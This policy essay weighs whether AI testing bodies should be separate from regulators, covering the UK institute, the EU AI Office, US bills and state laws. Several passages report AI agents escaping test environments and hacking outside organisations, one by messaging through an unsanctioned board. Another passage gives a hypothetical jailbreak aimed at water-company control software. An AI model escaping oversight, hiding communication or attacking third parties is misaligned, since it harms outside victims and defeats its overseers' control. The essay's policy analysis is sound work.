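In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that strong rewards for a task that is easy to measure draw effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. One remedy is to put the two kinds of task in separate jobs. In *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole applied related ideas to government agencies and argued that an agency with many missions may put in less effort overall, because outsiders find it harder to judge its performance.

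Licences and fines are easier to count than improvements in detecting sandbagging, so enforcement can draw attention away from research. ControlAI's plan would make this problem worse because it covers so much. It would require licences for data centres capable of more than 10¹⁷ calculations a second, roughly the top speed of a hundred Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip in 2023. A regulator with that many sites to license could easily end up with more inspectors than scientists, and ministers would ask about the licence backlog long before evaluation methods.

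American aviation separates the collection of safety reports from enforcement. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential scheme in 1975 for pilots to report mistakes and near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no such power, began to collect the reports the next year, as William Reynard and colleagues recount in *The Development of the NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1986). The FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days. Pilots are therefore candid with NASA partly because the FAA can punish them if they stay silent, whereas the UK institute has never had a separate enforcer to encourage candour. NASA can also remove a pilot's name from a report, but everyone in the AI industry could guess which company had built a particular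 frontier model.

### Three tests of the arguments

In April 2024, months after the UK institute's launch, Politico reported that most leading developers had still not let it test new models before release, despite what they had agreed around the time of the Bletchley summit. The institute denied that companies were failing to cooperate. By June Anthropic had given it Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test, and later that year OpenAI gave it o1. Parliament had passed no law requiring access, so these two companies evidently did not need a legal order to provide it.

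Fear of legislation may explain why some companies first cooperated with the institute, but it does not explain well why they continued. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its June 2024 manifesto and won the election in July. The government never passed its AI bill, but developers kept giving the institute access to their models for two more years. They had probably found the tests useful by then.

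#### The request of September 2026

The next failure came around the beginning of September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations without giving it to the UK institute. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The failure had begun in Washington, where the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models first, according to a Politico report of 24 September.

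A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The White House wanted to make sure American models were secure before companies shared them with partners. A senior American official said the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the government had not previously applied it in a way that shut the British out.

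The Trump administration dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The gap in access is usually given as 17 days, counted from Politico's report, but it was nearly six weeks if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1, which is longer than many pre-release tests last.

This episode is evidence against relying on goodwill, but only weak evidence that regulatory power would have solved the problem. Parliament would most naturally require tests for models on sale in Britain, and Mythos 5.1 was not on sale there. The Tony Blair Institute warned in 2024 that most AI development happens outside Britain, and that restricting models only in Britain would do little for safety. A broader law might cover every model from a company that does business in the country. Under such a law, Anthropic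 would have had to either break British law or refuse a request from its own government.

Still, a legal duty might have helped a little, because a company can refuse a request more comfortably when a law requires it to do the opposite. That would work only while Washington was making requests rather than giving orders, and the Trump administration had shown in June that it was willing to give orders.

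The institute's lack of enforcement powers did not protect its access either. METR, which also has no power over companies, tested Mythos 5.1 before release, while the British government could not. METR is American, and nationality seems to have mattered much more here than the power to punish companies.

#### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, citing national security. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic said it had to switch the models off for all customers to comply (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June after the Commerce Department reviewed its concerns (Miller, *Trump administration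 lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

The US center apparently ran its tests a few days before the shutdown, but they had little effect on the decision. Transformer reported that the center's director held technical meetings with Anthropic and government officials the following Monday, but that the pressure on the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access came from the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff.

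The center already belonged to the department that issued the order, but Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it. ControlAI's supporters could attribute what happened to the testers' lack of authority. However, a law could require the commerce secretary to obtain the center's assessment before restricting a model, and to explain any departure from it, without giving the center power over companies.

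There is no public sign that developers stopped cooperating with the center after its parent department had just shut down a product, though supporters of separation might have expected them to. The center was still testing frontier models that summer, and a company that refused would have risked offending a government with considerable informal power. The White House had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. In July two people told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026), although a White House official said the administration did not approve releases.

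American developers gave the center access voluntarily only in a narrow sense, because the government could block their products at short notice. A published law with clear limits might have worried them less than unpredictable orders did.

### Two weeks before release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in two weeks. Testers find that the model can break into control software that many water companies use when its filters are off. With the filters on, expert red-teamers need six hours to get the same result. The developer thinks six hours is enough protection, and a rival is about to launch a similar product.

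An evaluator without powers can show the developer's engineers the jailbreak that afternoon and test each repair. It can also ask the national cyber agency to help the water companies fix their software. Fixing the software may do more good than arguing with the developer, because it would protect the water supply from other models too. If the developer insists on its launch date, the evaluator can brief ministers and publish a warning that leaves out details an attacker could use. It cannot delay the launch, and it will need the developer's permission to test the next model.

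A standards body can do very little in two weeks unless it has prepared for the problem. If it has already published a method for measuring safeguards, the developer and the testers can at least agree on what "six hours" means. Government contracts might also require a model to withstand 40 hours of expert attack. The developer could still launch, but it would lose government customers until it improved the safeguards.

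If a regulator's own testers find a danger in a model, the regulator can order the developer to delay release, and its staff can check the repair within days. It needs to have set a threshold for such orders in advance, or the developer may persuade a court that it invented the rule for this case. The power to give orders might also prevent the regulator from finding the danger, because a developer that feared an order could supply the model with its filters on and offer only three days of access. Parliament could require fuller access, but it would have to foresee what testers need.

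If a regulator without testers receives two reports that disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate, it may struggle to judge between them. Unlike the evaluator, it can demand all the developer's test records, but it may have nobody who can interpret them in time. It will probably have to allow the launch or block it entirely, unless it trusts someone else's technical advice enough to choose a narrower remedy, such as keeping the model from new customers until a repair works.

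An evaluator and a separate regulator with no testers of its own could together do most of what a single body that both tests and enforces can. They would have to agree beforehand which findings the evaluator must pass on. If the evaluator reported only dangers above a published threshold, developers could discuss lesser faults with testers in confidence, much as pilots report their mistakes to NASA.

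But the water companies' problem would be above any sensible threshold. The regulator would hear about it the same day, whoever employed the testers, and the developer would know this before agreeing to the test. Separating the testers from the regulator can therefore help developers to be candid about ordinary faults, but it helps much less with the most dangerous ones. For those, a government would need a legal right to test the model, including with its filters off.

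## How does it work when one body both tests and enforces?

Since 2 August 2026, the European AI Office has had the legal right to demand access to a general-purpose model, test it and build a case for a fine. It has had these powers for only four months and has spent most of that time asking developers questions.

### An office inside the Commission

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, rather than a separate agency. Marcelin (2026) points out that the Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a research note for the European Parliament. The Commission built it from a directorate of DG CONNECT, its technology department, according to the law firm CMS's *Enforcement of the EU AI Act*. The office's staff do the daily work, but the Commission imposes the fines.

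National authorities enforce much of the AI Act, but only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so the office does not have to wait for 27 countries to get ready. Marcelin reports that by March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27.

The European AI Office has six units. The AI Safety unit does the technical work on models and the Regulation and Compliance unit does the legal work, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The other four, listed on the European Commission's *European AI Office* page, cover robotics, innovation policy, health and "AI for Societal Good".

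The law doesn't keep the testers' findings from the investigators. One of the two permitted purposes of an evaluation is to check whether a developer has complied with the Act.

### From a question to a fine

The Commission's powers escalate, and the Act sets out most of them in Article 90 (alerts from scientists), Article 92 (evaluations), Article 93 (orders to developers) and Article 101 (fines).

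The mildest power, in Article 91, is to request documents. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that these can include technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on a model. The office may first discuss its concerns with the developer in a "structured dialogue". The Commission also reserves the right to interview a company's staff, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026).

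The next step is an evaluation, which the office can begin if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of national representatives. The Commission can then demand access to the model and appoint independent experts to test it.

The extent of this access became clear only on 20 July 2026, when the Commission adopted its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. Testers can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the machines it runs on and everything the developer's own employees can use. The developer must remove technical limits that would seriously obstruct the test. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that record what the testers do, which would stop the company from learning the test and preparing its next model for it. On paper, this access is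 at least as good as what the UK institute gets by agreement.

Outside scientists can also prompt an evaluation. The Commission has appointed a scientific panel of 60 experts, which can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. An alert needs a simple majority of the members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a copy of the panel's rules. Getting 31 people to agree could be slow in an emergency. The alert does not oblige the Commission to act.

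If the Commission finds a problem, it can use Article 93 to ask a developer to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are called requests, ignoring one can lead to a fine. A developer can also offer its own remedy, and the Commission can then make it binding and close the matter.

Article 93 ties enforcement closely to testing. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so worrying documents alone are not enough. Oddly, the article does not require an evaluation before a recall, a much more drastic step, although a court would presumably want strong evidence.

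Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €300 million for a company with sales of €10 billion, and €15 million for one with sales of €100 million. The same ceiling applies to breaking the rules, withholding information, refusing access and ignoring a requested measure. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for withholding information or access, but the current text does not include one. The Commission must show intent or negligence, send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

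All this would take far longer than two weeks, but the procedural rules include a shortcut for cases like that of the vulnerable water companies. Where there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, and a dangerous ability is not in itself a breach. The lawyers would need the testers' help to argue that six hours of resistance to expert attack was inadequate protection.

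### The code of practice

The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't specify how. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives the detail in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers who sign the safety chapter agree to write down how they will manage systemic risks, to report to the AI Office on each model and, in most cases, to let independent evaluators test it.

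Under the code, developers and the evaluators they choose do most of the routine testing, and the office checks their reports. Its own evaluations are for cases where that isn't enough.

Signing the code is voluntary, and a developer can show compliance in another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and warned others to expect more requests for information. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. These modest advantages give developers a reason to sign.

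### What changed in August 2026

The duties had applied since August 2025, but for a year the office could only discuss them with developers, in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission still describes these dialogues as its "first tool of choice", and it intends to use its new powers when dialogue fails. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, though few of them are still at the frontier.

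The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, took effect in the last week of July. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but left the powers over models intact. It also extended the office's supervision to AI products built by the maker of the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and to AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For these, the office enforces the bans on manipulative systems and the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains.

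The office also opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on someone else's model. These channels could matter as much as the power to test, since an employee may know about a failed safety test that the developer left out of its report.

### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

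Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the requests did not cover every developer because the Commission had already been in close contact with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October she said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

The most serious case concerns the summer's AI agent incidents. On 14 October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had broken into three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily supplied documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests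 (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. If they are right, the office could punish a developer for selling a model that tends to break out, but not for the breakout itself. The Commission can reasonably answer that the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and that Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Neither argument is certain to succeed, since nobody at either company meant to run a test on Hugging Face. It may also matter whether a model was already on sale when the incident happened.

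The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, self-improving AI systems and the difficulty of monitoring models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. There is no public sign that the panel issued an alert. By early December, the Commission had not announced a compulsory evaluation, formal proceedings, an order or a fine. It might have started an evaluation in confidence, but outsiders can judge only the requests.

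So there is little evidence on whether enforcement spoils testing, though an earlier episode is more suggestive. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that in 2026, before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI gave it access to a new model while Anthropic was still under pressure to provide Claude Mythos. The UK institute, which cannot fine anyone, already had access to Mythos. Anthropic may have been warier of a future enforcer, or it may equally have preferred a team that had already tested its models for two years. OpenAI's decision shows that the prospect of fines does not deter every company.

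A Commission spokesman said at the time that the Commission would "ensure" access to Mythos after August if it needed to. It is not publicly known whether the Commission has done so.

Outside evaluators also have reason to be cautious about volunteering documents. If the Commission opens a case, the procedural rules treat anyone who volunteered documents for it as accepting that the accused company's outside lawyers and experts may see them.

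### Too few testers?

The oldest complaint about the EU AI Office is that it can't hire enough experts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* blames low pay, slow procedures and pressure to represent all the member states. In May 2024 the Commission said the office would open with more than 140 staff. Two years later, a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Virkkunen gave the same figure and added that more than 40 people worked in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

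At the end of July the Commission announced 38 more posts. Even if all of them went to the safety unit, it would have about 80 people, fewer than the UK institute's technical staff. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus has also added chatbots and online platforms to the office's work.

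The Commission also buys expertise. In May 2025 it invited bids for six contracts for technical help, worth €9 million in total, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). Five deal with particular risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Over three years, it will work with SecureBio, SaferAI and three subcontractors to develop threat scenarios and benchmarks and to test frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026).

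Few governments could recruit that range of specialists directly. But if all six contracts last three years, they provide €3 million a year, a small fraction of the UK institute's £66 million. When a contract ends, much of the knowledge leaves with the contractor. The office also has to find weaknesses in a test before a developer's lawyers do.

Independence is also hard to secure, because the organisations that can test frontier models often work for the companies that make them. Before appointing an expert to run a compulsory evaluation, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months, but it can still appoint someone who has had one. The field is small enough that the same people hold several roles. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, sits on the scientific panel, and so does Alessandro Abate, the office's lead scientific adviser.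 Panel members publish declarations of interest, which help, but an adviser to the office is not well placed to warn it that it has missed something.

### Pressure from Washington and from within

Most of the developers the office supervises are American. President Trump has objected to European fines on American technology companies, and in August 2025 he threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. A commissioner deciding whether to withdraw an American model would have to consider the risk of tariffs on exports such as cars, as well as the test results.

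The Commission replies that the rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. It sent its first requests to companies on three continents, which supports that. In September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned recalls as a last resort, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

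The lack of fines so far is weak evidence of timidity. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. A similar pace would be normal for the Commission but awkward for AI, since the model under investigation would probably have several successors by the time the Commission reached a decision.

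Critics also object that the Commission makes the policy it enforces. It proposed the Omnibus, helped draw up the code and wrote the procedural rules for its own cases, subject to a committee of member states. The office that investigates developers also runs programmes to get European companies to use AI. Virkkunen argues that these aims are compatible because enforcement leads to AI that people and businesses can trust.

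That is plausible for labelling deepfakes but much less so for recalling a model. If thousands of European companies had built products on the model, withdrawing it would hurt the adoption that other units in the office are supposed to encourage. The Court of Justice could correct an excessive fine, but probably nobody would sue over an evaluation that the office quietly decided not to start.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

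In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would combine testing and compulsion in a different way. It would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy.

| | European AI Office | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The office or experts the Commission appoints, in addition to developers' own testing | The Department of Energy, with independent assessors where feasible |
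| Models covered | All general-purpose models, with extra duties presumed above 10²⁵ calculations in training | Systems trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations |
| Rule before release | No general duty to wait for a state test | No release unless the developer takes part in the programme |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | At least $1 million for each day of violation |
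| Status | In force since 2 August 2026 | Not law |

Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights if the energy secretary asked for them. The department would run classified tests, including attacks by skilled red teams, and give each developer a formal report. In the programme's first year, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

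The ban applies only to developers that don't take part, and the bill sets no pass mark. A company that cooperated fully and received an alarming report could apparently still release its model. The department would therefore have guaranteed access to test models, but Congress would have to decide later whether anyone should act on the results. This avoids some of the European office's conflicts, because the testers would not be building a case for a fine over what they found. It also leaves the most dangerous findings without an obvious remedy.

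Neither design fully addresses the events of summer 2026, when agents attacked real organisations. The American ban would apply when a developer gave outsiders access to a model, but these agents were still with their developers. The department could have demanded information about the agents if they were above the threshold, but it could not have stopped the tests.

The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee. It faces the same January deadline as the House bill on the US center.

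## What would a regulator separate from the testing institute look like?

Britain has a testing institute but no AI regulator, so Parliament could still give legal powers over developers to a body that does not run the tests. *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by a group of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, sets out what the law lacks. In October the committee had heard from people who left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns, and then from the large developers and the UK institute, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

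### Ten gaps and who could fill them

The committee wants new legal powers over developers, but it also wants to protect the voluntary cooperation and skilled staff that the institute depends on. These aims are easier to reconcile if a separate body holds those powers. The committee adds that the government, which answers to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts, and that researchers should inform the decision.

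The left-hand column of this table lists the committee's ten gaps. The other columns illustrate how the work could be divided.

| Gap | What the institute could do | What needs legal authority |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or risk | Explain what tests can measure | Ministers propose limits and Parliament approves them |
| No legal right of access to models | Specify the access that testers need | Regulator orders the developer to provide it |
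| No independent verification of safety claims | Repeat a sample of the developer's tests | Regulator demands the claims and the records behind them |
| Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | Test methods of containment | Regulator inspects the company |
| No proof of safety before release | Judge whether the evidence supports the claim | Regulator delays release until it has the evidence |
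| No compulsory incident reporting | Find the technical cause | Regulator receives reports and penalises silence |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Check the repair | Regulator issues and lifts the order |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Test whether safeguards survive modification | Regulator sets a stricter rule for publishing weights |
| Poor liability and redress | Give courts technical evidence | Courts award compensation |
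| Little protection for whistleblowers | Assess technical allegations | Law protects the employee, and regulator follows up the complaint |

A British regulator with all these powers would still struggle to control what American and Chinese developers do at home, and the committee acknowledges that those developers build most of the leading models. If one of them published a model's weights, people in Britain could download them regardless of what the regulator had ordered.

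The committee doubts that any single approach would be enough. Alongside targeted rules, it suggests a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The general duty would matter most to a regulator because it would allow action on dangers that nobody had listed in advance. Britain's workplace safety law already imposes a duty of this kind. Employers must do what is "reasonably practicable" to keep people safe, and a prosecuted employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Under a similar law, an AI regulator would not have to prove that a better safeguard existed, but it would need testers to tell it whether the developer's argument made sense.

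Parliament would also have to decide how much of AI the regulator covers. In September another parliamentary committee called for a single independent regulator for all AI, with lighter duties for low-risk uses, as Heaton (2026) reports in *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose*. Someone refused a loan by an algorithm would then know where to complain. But such a regulator could receive thousands of complaints about ordinary software for every report about a frontier model. A regulator confined to frontier models could manage with a much smaller staff, but it would not help the loan applicant.

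Using an existing regulator might be quicker. Ofcom, the communications regulator, already enforces online safety law against foreign technology companies and can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. It knows how to demand documents from a company in California. It would still have to learn what a good test of a frontier model looks like, and it would have to divide its attention between AI and its other duties.

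### Two years of unfinished plans

MPs had noticed the access problem well before the 2026 report. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the science committee asked before the 2024 election that the next government name any developer that had refused pre-release access. A private member's bill from Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, would have created an "AI Authority". The House of Lords passed it in May 2024, but it lapsed when Parliament was dissolved for the election.

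In the July 2024 King's Speech, which set out its planned laws, the new Labour government promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said legislation would make the companies' voluntary agreements binding and put the institute at arm's length from ministers. The government postponed the bill in 2025, while it was also trying to stay close to the new Trump administration and settle a dispute over AI and copyright. Heaton notes that it had still not introduced a bill by September 2026.

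That summer's incidents revived the subject. On 4 September the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to the AI minister to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The minister, Narayan (2026), told Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that ministers were struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

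The government did propose one measure that month, a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly concerns the security of essential services. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would let the government inspect AI companies, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalise those that refused. A developer could come under the law as a "critical supplier" if, say, an energy company used its model. Smith opposes the clause and objects that the government introduced it too late for proper scrutiny. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, and the bill was still going through Parliament on 28 November, according to *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (Business Quarter, 2026).

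### What ministers have said since the report

Governments normally reply to a select committee within two months, which here means mid-January 2027. So far ministers have answered only in passing. On 30 November Burnham gave MPs four principles: human control of AI, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and AI for good. According to the transcript published by Byrne, Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies. Byrne said the principles echoed the committee's report, but they do not settle the committee's question of what happens if a company refuses to let the experts in.

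The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models on 6 December, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that if Britain legislated alone, it could lose access to foreign technology, including the models it needs to defend itself. The day before, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called for independent evaluation to become an established requirement, as safety assessment is in aviation and medicine.

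Reynolds is right that Britain needs foreign models more than their developers need British customers. The evidence that regulation drives models away is weaker. Smith cites a Centre for the Governance of AI finding that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, relative to the United States. Britain had no AI law, so the EU's AI Act can explain only part of the EU figure. The lack of a law also didn't stop the US government from interrupting British testers' access in September.

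The cyber bill also weakens Reynolds's position. If the October clause becomes law as proposed, the government will have compulsory powers over at least some developers and will need somebody competent to use them. Narayan seems to understand this. In his speech of 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he recalled that early laws protecting children in factories achieved little until Britain created an inspectorate in 1833. The inspectorate began with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

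### Korea, California and New York

South Korea already divides the work between a ministry and an institute. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the country's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and send the ministry the results. The ministry can demand documents, inspect a company and order it to stop or correct a breach. The institute contributes research and evaluations but cannot give orders.

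The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. A large developer would hardly notice such a fine, so the Korean case cannot yet show whether companies stay candid with a tester when its partner can impose serious penalties. The two bodies are not very separate either, since both belong to the state, and the ministry that enforces the law is also supposed to help the AI industry grow.

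California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Developers must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law gives neither the Office of Emergency Services nor the attorney general a right to test a model or delay its release.

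The Hugging Face incident shows why an office that receives reports needs technical advice. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can also count, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. According to Onwurah's letter, OpenAI's agents had escaped their limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. An emergency planner can't reasonably be expected to decide alone whether that was deception and whether it made a catastrophe more likely.

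New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The department has long inspected banks and insurers, so it should be good at noticing when a company has not followed its own procedures, though it will find it harder to notice when the procedures themselves are ineffective.

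Both states could ask the US center for help, but the center is not required to provide it. The House bill's limits on how governments may use developers' information would make cooperation harder and could leave state officials without the best technical evidence in the country.

### How findings would reach the regulator

Britain has a useful precedent in cybersecurity. The National Cyber Security Centre helps companies hit by cyberattacks, while the Information Commissioner's Office can fine them for failing to protect personal data. Under a 2023 agreement, the centre does not share details of a company's incident with the commissioner without the company's consent. The commissioner can also reduce a fine if the company sought the centre's help. These terms give companies a reason to contact the centre early.

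An AI institute could follow the same rule for ordinary faults, but not for the most serious ones, because a developer would refuse consent if its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The law would need a short list of findings that the institute must report within a day, even if the developer objects. The report should go straight to a named official at the regulator, with a copy to the developer, so that a minister who is trying to attract the company's investment cannot delay it.

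Incident reporting needs to be simpler. The cyber bill, as the government introduced it in 2025, required companies to report incidents to the regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre at the same time. If AI developers reported to the regulator and the testing institute together, the institute could start looking for the cause while the regulator decided whether anyone had broken the law.

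### Who may see the results

To order a short delay, the regulator needs only the institute's finding, an explanation of how the testers reached it and an honest statement of their doubts. It does not need the institute's informal messages to the developer's engineers. If the finding depends on secret information about weapons, a few officials with security clearance could read the full record at the institute.

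A fine requires stronger evidence, which the regulator should obtain using its own powers. In British air accident investigations, police need the High Court's permission to obtain statements that witnesses gave to the investigators, and must otherwise do their own interviews. Similar protection would help an AI institute stay open about its doubts, though it may mean that the developer has to provide some of the same evidence twice.

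The developer must be able to see and answer the case against it, but its rivals should not learn how its model works. Parliament and the public could get a summary that left out dangerous details.

### Who sets the threshold

Suppose a model could help an untrained person grow a dangerous virus. How much extra danger the public should tolerate is a political question, so ministers should propose a limit and Parliament should approve it. The institute can then design a trial that compares people who use the model with people who have only a search engine. The regulator uses that limit and the trial to write a rule, perhaps that a developer must delay release if the model doubles the proportion of people who complete the key steps.

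Scientists would be making policy if the institute chose that number alone, while ministers acting alone might pick something that no test can measure. Doubling may also be a bad rule, since a rise from 1% to 2% means something different from a rise from 30% to 60%. The regulator should therefore be able to change the number without a new Act. California has only partly solved this problem. Its Department of Technology will recommend updates each year to the law's definition of a frontier model, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

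### When the two disagree

The EU has long separated scientific advice from decisions about food. The European Food Safety Authority assesses the risks of a genetically modified food, and the European Commission proposes whether to allow it. The Commission's draft decision can depart from the Authority's opinion, but the Commission must then explain why.

An AI regulator could work under the same rule with a much shorter deadline. If the institute reported a serious danger and the regulator allowed the release anyway, the regulator would have to give written reasons within, say, five working days. If the reasons were secret, it would give them privately to a parliamentary committee. If the regulator was more worried than the institute, it could order a brief pause but would have to lift it unless a second test supported the concern.

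The rule for unresolved cases should depend on how the developer plans to release the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can offer it to a few customers while the dispute continues, and withdraw it if the institute turns out to be right. Published weights cannot be withdrawn, so the regulator should usually delay their publication when there is doubt, and delay a limited service less often.

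### Costs of the separation

Companies would reasonably complain about answering to two bodies. The regulator and the institute could share a single form for routine information about a model, but sharing everything would destroy the confidentiality that persuades developers to talk to the testers. Some duplication is therefore unavoidable if the two bodies are separate.

The shortage of experts is a more serious objection. Metreweli put the institute's funding at £80 million a year, compared with worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion. If a new regulator needed 25 technical staff and hired them all from the institute, the institute would lose up to a quarter of its technical staff. Lending staff to the regulator for six months at a time would do less damage. But the lent staff should not work on a penalty case against a company whose models they had tested, or developers would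 stop believing that the two bodies were separate.

People also move between government and the companies. Onwurah complained in her letter that Matt Clifford, who had helped arrange the first testing agreements, was taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public research funder. A regulator could forbid its leaders to hold company posts while in office, and make them wait before joining a company they had supervised. Long waiting periods would put off some of the best candidates, so it would be sensible to apply the strictest rules only to those who decide cases.

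A fixed deadline could limit delay. If the regulator had not acted within ten working days, for instance, the developer could release the model. The ten days should start only when the testers have the access they asked for, because otherwise a developer could hand over the model on the ninth day. A deadline would also tempt a short-staffed regulator to let difficult cases through, which is hard to prevent except by giving it enough staff.

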